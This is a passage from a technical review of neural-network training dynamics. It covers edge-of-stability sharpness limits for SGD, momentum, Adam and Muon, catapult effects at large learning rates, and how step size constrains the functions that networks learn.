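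Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with a squared-error loss. Batch sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there, whatever the batch size. Full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time but at a lower level, which was lower still for smaller batches. Above a critical batch size, which depends on η, this level approached the value for full-batch training. A calculation that holds the weights fixed and varies only the batch size suggests that the gap between full-batch sharpness and 2/η should shrink as a power of the batch size. The measured gaps did not follow this power law, because runs with different batch sizes also arrive at different weights.

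A fluctuating loss is not enough to show that SGD is at a stability limit, because gradient noise makes the loss fluctuate even on a bowl-shaped loss with low curvature and a safe learning rate. Beneventano tests for the limit by restarting training from a checkpoint with a slightly larger learning rate or a slightly smaller batch. The loss spikes if the run was at the limit, but fluctuates only a little more if the run was just noisy. In the experiments, these changes produced spikes only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Full-batch sharpness was below both the old and new limits, so it could not have triggered the spikes.

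When Andreyev and Beneventano instead cut the learning rate partway through a run, sharpening resumed, but the full-batch sharpness ended lower than in a run that had used the small learning rate from the start. The final full-batch sharpness can therefore depend on earlier settings as well as the final ones.

They also compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with three kinds of noisy full-batch gradient descent. Only the variant that randomly reweighted the training examples, and so preserved the differences between minibatch Hessians, kept the full-batch sharpness well below 2/η, while adding Gaussian noise to the gradients did not. Theories that treat SGD as gradient descent plus gradient noise, including the idealized noisy descent that Larsson showed is pulled towards regions of lower λ, therefore leave out the variation in curvature that limits SGD.

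The theory behind batch sharpness is weaker than the measurements. Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that, on a quadratic approximation of the loss, the average squared minibatch gradient grows exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin. This is false for some quadratics. Suppose that one batch in ten has curvature 300 and the rest have 50, again with a shared minimum. At η = 0.01, batch sharpness is 250, above the limit of 200, yet the mean squared distance from the minimum shrinks by 37.5% per step. It is still unexplained why networks should settle where this particular ratio equals 2/η. The experiments cover only image classification by SGD without momentum.

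With momentum, the limit depends on batch size. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that batch sharpness settles at 2(1 + μ)/η for large batches, which is the full-batch value, but at 2(1 − μ)/η for small ones. At η = 0.01 and μ = 0.9, these are 380 and 20. The lower value is the limit for plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − μ), which is the total step size that each gradient eventually receives through momentum. Compared with plain SGD at the same learning rate, momentum therefore allows training in sharper regions when batches are large but confines it to flatter ones when they are small.

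### Adam

Suppose for now that Adam's preconditioner *P*, whose diagonal entries are $1/(\sqrt{\hat v} + \delta)$, stays fixed. In the rescaled coordinates $z = P^{-1/2}w$, Adam becomes ordinary gradient descent with momentum, and the Hessian of the loss becomes

$$P^{1/2} H P^{1/2}.$$

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the preconditioned sharpness. If *H* is diagonal, preconditioning divides each parameter's curvature by the typical size of its gradient.

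Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue *s*, let *x* be the distance from the minimum. The momentum average obeys $m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\,s\,x_t$, and the step is $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, m_{t+1}$. Eliminating *m* gives

$$x_{t+1} = \left(1 + \beta_1 - \eta(1-\beta_1)s\right)x_t - \beta_1 x_{t-1}.$$

Solutions have the form $x_t = z^t$, where *z* is a root of

$$z^2 - \left(1 + \beta_1 - \eta(1-\beta_1)s\right)z + \beta_1 = 0.$$

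The swings die out as long as both roots are smaller than 1 in size. The product of the roots is β₁, so a complex pair has size $\sqrt{\beta_1}$ and is harmless. As *s* grows, stability first fails when a real root reaches −1. Setting *z* = −1 gives the threshold:

$$s = \frac{2 + 2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta}.$$

At the usual β₁ = 0.9, this limit is 38/η, or 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. It is 19 times the limit without momentum because gradients that change sign at every step mostly cancel in the average, leaving it only (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), or 1/19, the size of each gradient.

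Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, derived this threshold for "frozen Adam", which keeps the preconditioner fixed, and then tested real Adam, which keeps updating it. In full-batch training, the preconditioned sharpness typically rose to 38/η and stayed there. They examined eight adaptive optimizers in all, each with its own threshold. Similar effects appeared with minibatches, in a ResNet-50 image classifier and in transformers trained to translate text, most clearly when the batches were large. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) derives the same momentum condition in a different way. Gilmer and colleagues had already seen the preconditioned sharpness follow the schedule for warm-up, the early period when practitioners gradually raise the learning rate.

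Adam's limit constrains the ordinary sharpness much less than gradient descent's does. In the experiments of Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, Adam's preconditioned sharpness could stay at 38/η while the ordinary sharpness kept rising. Suppose the curvature along some parameter is 380 and the typical gradient is 0.01, which gives a preconditioned curvature of 38,000. If training moves to a place where the curvature is 1,140 and the typical gradient is 0.03, the preconditioned curvature is still 38,000, because the curvature has tripled and Adam's steps have shrunk to a third. An adaptive method's limit alone is therefore not enough to predict how sharp its solutions will be.

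### How closely optimizers follow their predicted limits

A real training run need not settle at the threshold derived on a quadratic. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested this by training a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with thirteen full-batch optimizers, each at five learning rates. They divided the measured sharpness (preconditioned where appropriate) by the predicted threshold and took the median over the part of the run near the limit. The predicted ratio is 1, but the measured ratio ranged from 0.79 to 21.07.

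Even for plain gradient descent, the median ratio of sharpness to 2/η rose from 0.90 to 1.62 as the learning rate increased. Adam and gradient descent with momentum stayed slightly below their thresholds. AdaGrad, an older method that divides each gradient by the square root of the sum of all its past squares, had the largest ratio.

Lee and Lee explain that sharpness measures the curvature in the most curved direction, but the optimizer moves in a different one. They therefore calculate a second ratio along the actual step. The slope alone would reduce the loss by some amount, and the ratio is the fraction of that reduction that the curvature cancels. When the ratio is 1, the loss stays the same.

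| Optimizer | Sharpness relative to the predicted limit | Share of the predicted fall lost to curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Adam | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AdamW | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| AdaGrad, highest learning rate | 21.07 | 1.00 |

The agreement in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the second ratio is near 1 whenever the loss changes much less than the slope alone would suggest. The ratio equals 1 minus a fraction, which is the actual change in the loss divided by the change predicted from the slope. A run whose loss bounces up and down while slowly falling has a small fraction on average. For plain gradient descent, the ratio is Litman's average curvature along a step, divided by 2/η. It takes little compute and can be used to check whether a run is at its limit, but it does not predict the sharpness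 that the run will reach. That sharpness also depends on how far the steps deviate from the sharpest direction, and with AdaGrad the deviation can be very large.

In a follow-up, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) asked what the optimizer does before a run reaches its limit. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, and compared ten optimizers without preconditioning, including SGD, two forms of momentum and some less common ways of averaging past gradients. Every run of a given network started from the same weights, used batches of 4,096 images and lasted 200,000 steps, with learning rates from 10⁻⁷ up to the point of divergence.

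The optimizers differ in how far each gradient eventually moves the weights. With ordinary momentum, the total movement is η/(1 − μ) times the gradient, so a learning rate of 0.001 with μ = 0.9 amounts to 0.01. When Lee and Lee rescaled the learning rates to account for this difference, the loss and sharpness of the different optimizers fell on almost the same curves over a wide range of rates, though the curves differed between networks. Sharpness dropped below its starting value at the lowest rates and rose at higher ones.

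The curves separated where the runs reached their limits. At μ = 0.9, ordinary momentum and Nesterov's version, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current position, had nearly identical curves up to that point. For a rescaled learning rate *h*, the formulas give different limits, 38/*h* for ordinary momentum and about 13.6/*h* for Nesterov's. After the curves separated, the sharpness followed each optimizer's own limit, and three different networks trained with the same optimizer had the same limit.

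This is good evidence that the landscape and the starting point determine the route while the steps are small, at least for optimizers without preconditioning. The agreement is also expected, because small steps approximate gradient flow however the optimizer averages its gradients. We can learn little about finished solutions from the lowest learning rates, since 200,000 steps at 10⁻⁷ amount to a total gradient-flow time of only 0.02, and the loss had hardly moved. The study did not include Adam, which rescales every direction differently and so need not follow the same route even with infinitesimal steps. Two runs with matching loss and sharpness may also have learned different functions.

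### Language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct test so far in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They trained GPT-style language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters, using AdamW and mostly FineWeb, a dataset of web text, and examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs.

Their method replaces the threshold formula with a simulation. At each checkpoint, they freeze the preconditioner and replace the loss of every minibatch with its quadratic approximation. They then run the optimizer on these approximations for a fixed number of steps at a range of learning rates. The lowest rate at which the weights diverge is the critical learning rate. If it is close to the rate used in training, the model is at the edge of stability. The simulation includes the variation in curvature between batches, so it needs neither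 batch sharpness nor the value of 38.

The simulation first has to deal with negative curvature. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue −*c*, each step on the quadratic model multiplies the distance from the stationary point along that direction by 1 + η*c*. The simulation therefore diverges at any learning rate, and lowering η only delays this. Cai and colleagues found negative eigenvalues throughout pre-training, although after warm-up they were less than a tenth as large in magnitude as the biggest positive one, and real training did not diverge. They call this state the edge of convexity. Before looking for the critical learning rate, they add just enough upward curvature to the quadratic model to cancel the negative curvature.

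If a run stops where the loss has negative curvature in some directions, it has not reached a minimum, so the geometry-first account's free-energy comparison between regions does not apply directly to that point.

With the negative curvature cancelled, many checkpoints were close to their critical learning rate. In one example, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training rate and diverged at 1.2 times. But the edge of stability was not universal:

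- **Batch size.** In the smallest models, runs with batches of 512 and 1,024 spent more of training at the edge than those with 256. Below a threshold batch size, which varied with the dataset, the simulation remained bounded at every learning rate tested once the early phase was over.
- **Learning-rate decay.** When the learning rate dropped late in training, as it usually does in language-model training, the run left the edge. After a modest cut, the critical rate sometimes fell back to the new training rate. After a large one, it stayed well above it for the rest of the run.
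- **Excessive learning rates.** With a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average only about a tenth of the training rate. These runs went on training, but their final loss was higher.

The result for small batches seems to conflict with Andreyev and Beneventano, whose batch sharpness reached 2/η at every batch size. The difference may come from the task, the optimizer or the definition. Batch sharpness is a curvature along the gradient, whereas Cai and colleagues measure how close the whole system is to diverging. The two measures can disagree, as in the example with curvatures of 50 and 300. For ResNets trained by SGD on CIFAR-10, Cai and colleagues' simulation placed most checkpoints in the middle of training at the edge.

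For language models, the limit seems to act mainly in the long middle part of training, while the learning rate is high. By the end, it often no longer restricts the run, although the run may still be in a region it reached because of the earlier limit. The largest model tested is far smaller than current commercial ones, and Cai and colleagues leave Muon for future work.

### No common measure of flatness

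Each optimizer's limit applies to curvature measured with that optimizer's own definition of step length. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalized sharpness, the largest curvature along any step of length 1 under a chosen norm. The ordinary norm gives the usual sharpness, and Adam's rescaling gives the preconditioned version. Spectral gradient descent, which is closely related to Muon, measures a change in a weight matrix by the most it can stretch a vector of length 1. In the paper's experiments, the generalized sharpness of each method rose and then oscillated around or above 2/η.

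Two metrics can put the same solutions in opposite orders. Suppose that solution A has curvatures of 400 and 1 along its two parameters, solution B has 100 along both, and the typical minibatch gradient is ten times larger at A:

| Solution | Ordinary sharpness | Typical gradient, both parameters | Preconditioned sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.1 | 4,000 |
| B | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

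Full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.01 has a limit of 200, so it can stay at B but not at A. Adam at η = 0.005 has a limit of 7,600, so it can stay at A but not at B. The learning coefficient is 1 at both solutions, but the area of near-solutions around A is five times larger. The landscape therefore favors A if volume is the criterion.

With Adam, the order depends on more than the weights. The preconditioner is computed from recent gradients, which are noisier and therefore larger when batches are smaller. Two runs at the same weights but with different batch sizes have different preconditioned sharpness, so one may be stable where the other is not. The learning coefficient does not depend on the preconditioner, because a fixed rescaling of the parameters multiplies every volume by the same constant and leaves the exponent unchanged.

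If the free energy ranks regions and the training method selects among them, the factor *s*(*R*) must therefore come from a separate stability calculation for each optimizer. No one has yet done that calculation for Muon. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) derived the preconditioner implicit in Muon's update and trained networks with it on CIFAR-10. They found that Muon remained stable above the threshold that bounds Adam and RMSProp, but left its exact boundary open.

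## How does a large learning rate throw training out of a sharp region?

In a run at the edge of stability, sharpness usually starts below 2/η and climbs to that limit. If the learning rate is too large for the curvature at the starting point, sharpness starts above the limit instead. The loss then shoots up within a few steps, as it would on a quadratic, but it often comes back down, and training continues in a flatter region. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) named this the catapult effect in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* and derived it in a small network.

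### A two-layer model

The network has two layers of weights, *u* and *v*, with *n* entries each, and no nonlinearity. It has a single training input, 1, with target 0. The output and the loss are

$$f = \frac{u\cdot v}{\sqrt n}, \qquad L = \tfrac12 f^2,$$

and one step of gradient descent gives

$$u' = u - \frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,v, \qquad v' = v - \frac{\eta f}{\sqrt n}\,u.$$

Let κ be (‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖²)/*n*. This is the squared length of the gradient of *f*, and it equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero. Multiplying out *u*′ · *v*′ and ‖*u*′‖² + ‖*v*′‖² gives two equations that no longer contain the individual weights:

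$$f' = f\left(1 - \eta\kappa + \frac{\eta^2 f^2}{n}\right), \qquad \kappa' = \kappa + \frac{\eta f^2}{n}\,(\eta\kappa - 4).$$

Both equations are exact. While *f*² is small compared with *n*, the first reduces to the bowl calculation, which multiplies *f* by 1 − ηκ at each step. In the second, the curvature falls whenever ηκ is below 4, by an amount proportional to *f*², so a growing error reduces the curvature that caused the growth.

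With η = 1 and *n* = 100, the limit on κ is 2. A run that starts at *f* = 1 and κ = 3 goes as follows:

| Step | Output *f* | Loss | Curvature κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 1.98 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 7.53 | 2.95 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 24.39 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 41.47 | 2.20 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 5.77 | 0.71 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −0.94 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

For three steps the error nearly doubles each time and the curvature hardly changes. At step 4 the curvature is still above the limit, but η²*f*²/*n* has reached 0.83, which shrinks the factor multiplying *f* from −1.20 to −0.37. The same large error lowers the curvature by 1.49 in one step. From then on κ is below 2, the loss falls at every step, and κ settles at about 0.18.

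The error has to grow to roughly √*n* before the curvature responds, so the number of steps needed to escape is proportional to log *n*. If the error doubles at each step, a network with a million hidden units escapes in about ten steps.

### Three phases

Other learning rates from the same starting point give very different runs:

| Learning rate η | Limit 2/η | Highest loss | Final curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
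| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 (at the start) | 2.98 |
| 0.75 | 2.67 | 3.7 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 41 | 0.18 |
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 94 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | diverges | none |

Lewkowycz and colleagues distinguish three phases. In the lazy phase, where η is below 2/κ at the start, the curvature barely changes and the network behaves like a linear model. Between 2/κ and 4/κ, which is 0.67 to 1.33 here, the run catapults. Above 4/κ, the second equation raises the curvature instead of lowering it, and the loss grows without bound. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) notes that the boundary at 2/κ becomes sharper as the network gets wider, and compares it to a phase transition.

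The final curvature does not fall steadily as the learning rate rises. Each step multiplies κ² − 4*f*²/*n* by (1 − η²*f*²/*n*)², so a swing with |*f*| close to √*n*/η removes most of the curvature. At η = 1 the largest swing comes close to √*n*/η. At η = 1.25 it exceeds √*n*/η, and the run ends in a sharper place than at η = 1.

### Real networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on deep networks trained by SGD with a squared-error loss. They measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a small step on one training example changes the outputs on the others. In the two-layer model this eigenvalue is κ.

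They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a Wide ResNet (a convolutional image classifier) on CIFAR-10. At learning rates below 2/κ, which was 6.25 for the first network and 0.18 for the second, the curvature stayed constant at first. At learning rates above 2/κ, the loss rose and fell back within ten steps, and the curvature settled below 2/η. In the Wide ResNet, the curvature rose before it fell, which cannot happen in the two-layer model at learning rates below 4/κ.

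Networks with ReLU units kept training at learning rates up to about 12/κ, three times the maximum the model predicted. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggest that ReLU units may reduce curvature in a second way, but they do not identify it.

They also replaced a ReLU network, ten steps into training, with its linear approximation at that point. For learning rates up to about 4/κ, the linear model ended with the same accuracy as the full network. The first ten steps had set the network's features, and the remaining training only fitted a linear model to them. The best test accuracy usually came from learning rates in the catapult range, although for one convolutional network accuracy was flat across learning rates when every run trained for the same product of η and step count.

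Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, mapped how these boundaries move with depth and width. They expressed the learning rate as *c*/*S*₀, where *S*₀ is the sharpness at the start, so a quadratic loss would diverge above *c* = 2. For two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss, the values of *c* at which the behavior changed over the first ten steps were:

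| Event | 5 layers, width 512 | 10 layers, width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rises before it falls | 2.82 | 36.75 |
| Sharpness also rises before it falls | 5.65 | 39.39 |
| Training diverges | 17.14 | 48.50 |

In deep or narrow networks there is a wide range above *c* = 2 where the sharpness drops steeply but the loss never rises. This follows partly from the equation for *f*, which implies that the first step increases the loss only if ηκ exceeds 2 + η²*f*²/*n*. The extra term is larger when *n* is small. When Kalra and Barkeshli set the initial output to zero, the loss began to rise at the same *c* for every width and depth, which confirmed that the initial output matters. The two-layer model cannot account for a value as high as 36.75, since it diverges at a much smaller value.

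To check whether the catapult had carried the weights over a ridge, they then measured the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the weights after ten steps. In the wider network, a barrier appeared on this line only at *c* = 5.65 and above. Between 2.82 and 5.65, the training loss spiked even though the loss did not rise along the straight line. In the narrower network, they found no barrier at any learning rate. A catapult can therefore end at a flatter point in the valley where it began. The idea that training is thrown from one basin into another fits only the largest learning rates in the wider network.

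Most of this work uses squared error. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports a catapult to flatter minima with logistic and exponential losses too, depending on how separable the classes are. With cross-entropy, Kalra and Barkeshli saw the loss begin to rise only when *c* was about 4 or more.

### Catapults under SGD

With minibatches, each batch has its own curvature and therefore its own maximum learning rate. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) analyzes the two-layer model when each step uses one training example. An example with input *s* multiplies *f* by roughly 1 − ηκ*s*², and the long-run growth of the error depends on the average of log |1 − ηκ*s*²| over the examples.

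In one of their cases, η is 0.3, κ is 4/3, and the inputs are 1 (drawn 60% of the time) and 3 (40%). The full-batch limit on κ is 1.59, so full-batch gradient descent converges. Under SGD, each step multiplies the error by 0.6 or −2.6, depending on the input drawn. The average logarithm of the absolute values of these factors is 0.08, which is positive, so the error eventually grows until there is a large spike. They also construct a dataset on which full-batch gradient descent spikes and SGD most likely converges without a spike.

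If the average is negative but at least one example is over its own limit, a large spike is possible, with a probability that shrinks as a power of *n*/η. The exponent can be very small. For one dataset of three inputs and a width of 10¹², the estimated chance of a spike is about one in four when κ is 3.14/η and about one in 80 when κ is 3.95/η, so the sharper starting point is less likely to produce a spike. Gess and Heydecker also prove that, in this model, curvature is exponentially unlikely to fall substantially without a large spike.

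Do the loss spikes of ordinary SGD have this cause? Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Catapults in SGD*, tested this by computing the maximum learning rate for each batch. In a first experiment, they trained on single examples with a learning rate that was too high for only one of them, and the loss spiked only when that example came up. They then trained three networks on 128 CIFAR-10 images in batches of 32, and counted how often the learning rate exceeded the batch's maximum at the steps where the training loss went up:

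| Network | Share of loss increases |
|---|---|
| Two-layer | 97.32% |
| Five-layer fully connected | 96.17% |
| Five-layer convolutional | 94.67% |

Nearly every rise in the loss came with a learning rate that was too large for the batch, but these numbers don't include how often such a learning rate led to a rise. Other measurements strengthen the case that the spikes were catapults. The kernel's largest eigenvalue dropped at each spike, and the spike was confined to the kernel's top eigenvector while the rest of the loss kept falling almost steadily. These experiments used small subsets of image data, so they leave open whether the loss spikes in large language-model training are catapults.

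Zhu and colleagues also connect catapults to feature learning, the process by which a network comes to respond to the input directions that matter for the task. They measured which input directions most affected a network's output and scored how well these matched the true function's, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a synthetic task, moving from full-batch training to batches of five raised the agreement from 0.81 to 0.95 and lowered the test loss from 0.74 to 0.42. Smaller batches also produced more catapults. When they cut the learning rate to a twentieth, batch size made little difference. This control rules out an effect of batch size alone, but combining a high learning rate with small batches also increases gradient noise, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of catapults.

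### One escape or a standing balance

In both a catapult and the edge of stability, swings across a valley lower the curvature. A catapult happens when the curvature starts above the limit. In the two-layer model, nothing raises κ while it is below 4/η, so once the curvature has dropped below the limit, it stays there and the run converges. At the edge of stability, progressive sharpening keeps raising the curvature, and the swings keep offsetting the increase.

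The same run can catapult early and later train at the edge of stability. Kalra and Barkeshli describe four stages: an early transient, when any catapult happens; a plateau with low sharpness; progressive sharpening; and a late stage when the sharpness stays near 2/η (with squared error). A run that catapulted far below the limit can therefore end with the same sharpness as one that approached the limit from below. The two runs may still differ in their features, since the catapult may have changed which features later training had to work with.

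Neither description applies if the learning rate is too large for every minimum. Chen and Bruna (2023) study this case in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*. In the network *abx* from earlier, with loss ½(*ab* − 1)², the flattest solution has a sharpness of 2, so no solution is stable when η is above 1. At η = 1.1, a run that starts close to (1, 1) doesn't diverge but ends up alternating between *ab* = 0.66 and *ab* = 1.25 indefinitely. Chen and Bruna prove that such two-step cycles exist around minima when the higher derivatives of the loss satisfy a mild condition.

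### The cut-off and the landing place

In a catapult, the landscape sets the curvature of the starting region, and the learning rate only sets the cut-off for how sharp a region training can stay in. With the same loss and starting point, one learning rate can therefore leave the run where it is while another moves it to a region a fraction as sharp. This is the pattern to expect if the landscape ranks regions and the training method rules some of them out, so it is not evidence that the optimizer alone decides where training ends. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which the loss has a sharp local minimum and a broad global one. Without any minibatch noise, a small learning rate leaves the run in the sharp minimum, while a larger one sends it to the broad minimum because that is the only other one available.

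When many solutions lie below the cut-off, the two-layer model can be used to test whether volume predicts which one the catapult reaches. Lewkowycz and colleagues draw the starting weights from a standard normal distribution. If the Bayesian prior is the same distribution and there is enough data to concentrate the posterior on zero-loss solutions, the posterior density of the curvature κ is proportional to κ^(*n*−2) *e*^(−*n*κ/2). For *n* = 100, its mean is 1.98 and its standard deviation is 0.20.

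With a typical starting point of κ = 2 and *f* = 1 and a learning rate of 1.5, the curvature limit is 1.33, and iterating the two equations gives a final curvature of 0.15. If the learning rate only excluded solutions above the limit, the run should end between 1.1 and 1.33, where the rest of the posterior is concentrated. Solutions with a curvature below 0.2 have less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the remaining posterior weight. So although the limit explains why the run leaves the sharp region in this model, posterior volume does not explain where it ends.

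The number makes this result look like stronger evidence against the geometry-first account than it is. As in the two-parameter example, λ is ½ at all of these solutions and so cannot rank them, and their posterior weights differ only through terms that do not grow with the amount of data. The model also has nothing like progressive sharpening, which in a real network would push the curvature back up towards the limit.

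Experiments on real networks suggest that whether training converges depends on how the learning rate reaches its final value, as well as on the cut-off. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate of full-batch gradient descent in stages, setting off a new catapult each time. The runs ended up converging at learning rates that made training diverge when used from the start. In the two-layer model, this happens because a catapult lowers the curvature. From κ = 3, a learning rate of 1.5 diverges, but after a catapult at η = 1 has brought the curvature down to 0.18, any rate up to about 11 is stable. Two runs with the same final learning rate and landscape can therefore end differently, so predicting the result requires the whole schedule and the starting point.

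Large steps may also make it hard to predict where training ends up, even when all of these are known. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026) cites a proof by Kong and Tao that gradient descent becomes chaotic on losses with structure at several scales when the learning rate is large enough, and can therefore escape local minima without noise. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) finds chaotic ranges of the learning rate in a one-parameter example and suggests that they occur in larger networks too. In a chaotic run, a tiny change in the starting weights can change the path completely, so the useful prediction is a distribution of endpoints over many starts. The geometry-first account predicts such a distribution, but neither paper compares the endpoints with the volume of the regions around them.

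## Does the learning rate change what a network learns?

Runs with different learning rates usually end at different parameters, but different parameters can compute the same function, as all the points on the curve *ab* = 1 do in the two-parameter network *abx*. Generalization, which is how well a network does on inputs outside its training data, depends only on the function. Showing that the learning rate affects generalization therefore requires showing that the networks' outputs differ, not just their weights or sharpness.

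### One function at many levels of sharpness

Rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can greatly increase the sharpness without changing the function, as the move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) on that curve does. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used such rescalings in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) to challenge the idea that flat minima generalize better. Rescaling can make a network that generalizes well extremely sharp without changing its test error.

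Rescaling cannot lower the sharpness indefinitely, however. Suppose the network *abx* has to learn *cx* instead of *x*, with loss ½(*ab* − *c*)². Its sharpness at a solution is *a*² + *b*², which is at least 2|*c*|. At η = 0.1 the limit 2/η is 20, so gradient descent can settle on a solution for 5*x*, whose lowest sharpness is 10, but not on any solution for 20*x*, whose lowest is 40. A learning rate rules out a function only if the function's lowest sharpness is above 2/η. Otherwise, it rules out only some of the parameter settings that compute the function.

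Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, describe a case where large steps rearrange the parameters without changing the function. Their networks multiply the input by a series of matrices, with no nonlinearity, along several parallel pathways whose outputs add up. Under gradient flow, a pathway that starts slightly ahead of the others grows faster and ends up carrying a whole component of the target by itself. If the pathways have *L* layers each and pathway *h* carries a share σ_h of the component, the sharpness due to that component is

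$$L\sum_h \sigma_h^{\,2-2/L}.$$

With two pathways of 20 layers and a component of strength 1, the sharpness is 20 if one pathway carries the whole component and 10.7 if they share it equally. Learning rates between 0.1 and about 0.187 therefore make the single-pathway solution unstable but keep the balanced one stable. In experiments at these rates, training first concentrated the component in one pathway, as gradient flow does. Once the sharpness passed 2/η, oscillations moved part of the component to the other pathway until the split was even enough to be stable.

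At zero loss, the pathways' matrices must add up to the target matrix, so all the solutions give the same output for every input. The learning rate determines how the target matrix is split among the pathways, but it can't affect generalization here. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small network with tanh units. They measured each pathway's share but not the outputs on new inputs.

### Functions that a stable minimum can compute

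A small change to the network *abx* gives a diagonal linear network, where the learning rate also affects which function is learned. This network multiplies each input by its own product of two parameters and adds the results. Suppose it has two inputs, with products β₁ and β₂, and is trained on one example, the input (2, 1) with target 1. Every pair (β₁, β₂) with 2β₁ + β₂ = 1 fits this example, but different pairs give different functions. For the new input (0, 1), the pair (½, 0) returns 0 and the pair (0, 1) returns 1.

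For a pair (β₁, β₂) that fits the training data, the lowest possible sharpness is 2(4|β₁| + |β₂|), which is 4 for (½, 0) and 2 for (0, 1). If all four parameters start at 0.01 and the steps are tiny, β₁ grows faster because its input is larger, and training ends near (0.497, 0.007). At η = 0.6, the stability limit 2/η is about 3.33, so no solution with β₁ above ⅓ is stable. Training oscillates around the solutions, each pair of swings moves weight from the first input to the second, and the run settles only when β₁ is ⅓ or less. The network's output for the input (0, 1) is then at least ⅓, compared with 0.007 when the steps are tiny.

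Even, Pesme and colleagues studied diagonal linear networks in general in a 2023 paper. Kim and Lee cite it as evidence that gradient descent favors flat minima in a way gradient flow does not. In the example, the learning coefficient λ is ½ at every solution, so it cannot be used to rank the functions that different learning rates lead to.

For ReLU networks, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked out which functions a stable minimum can compute when there is one input and one hidden layer. Such a network computes a line with kinks, one wherever a unit switches on or off. With a squared-error loss and a perfect fit to the data, the sharpness is at least

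$$1 + 2\sum_k |\Delta_k|\, g(x_k),$$

where Δ_k is the change in slope at the kink *x_k*, and *g* is a weight that depends on the training inputs. The 1 comes from the constant that the network adds to its output, since changing that constant moves every prediction at the same rate. Setting the sharpness to its limit of 2/η gives

$$\sum_k |\Delta_k|\, g(x_k) \le \frac{1}{\eta} - \frac12.$$

This bound applies to functions, because rescaling the weights doesn't move or change any kink. A larger learning rate allows less total bending, but the weight *g* is largest in the middle of the data and very small near the edges, where the learning rate hardly restricts the function. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, *g* is about 0.14 at 0 and 0.00017 at 0.9. At η = 0.1, a single kink can therefore change the slope by at most 68 at 0 but by up to 55,000 at 0.9.

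### Noisy labels

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, added a term that grows with the remaining training loss, which extends the bound to networks that do not fit the data perfectly. The extended bound covers any point where the sharpness is at most 2/η, so it also applies to runs that stay near the edge of stability without converging. It does not include the number of hidden units.

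The extended bound implies that large steps prevent a network from memorizing noise. Suppose the true function is zero, the labels are random noise with standard deviation σ, and the *n* inputs are evenly spaced. A function that passes through every label has to change slope at most points. Neighboring inputs are about 1/*n* apart, so the slopes are of order σ*n*, and the changes in slope add up to a total of order σ*n*². The sharpness of any such solution is at least of this order, so gradient descent cannot settle there unless η is of order 1/*n*² or smaller. Doubling the dataset cuts the largest learning rate that permits memorization to a quarter.

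Qiao and colleagues also bound the error away from the edges of the data. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound falls as *n*^(−4/5), the best possible rate for functions with limited bending. Networks that behave like linear models throughout training cannot do better than *n*^(−2/3) in the worst case. With ten times as much data, the first bound shrinks by a factor of 6.3 and the second by 4.6. The proof assumes that the training loss is lower than the true function's loss on the same noisy data. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a low loss, but it did in their simulations over a wide range of learning rates. The fitted functions had fewer kinks as the learning rate rose. The error first fell and then rose, because a very large learning rate also rules out the true function.

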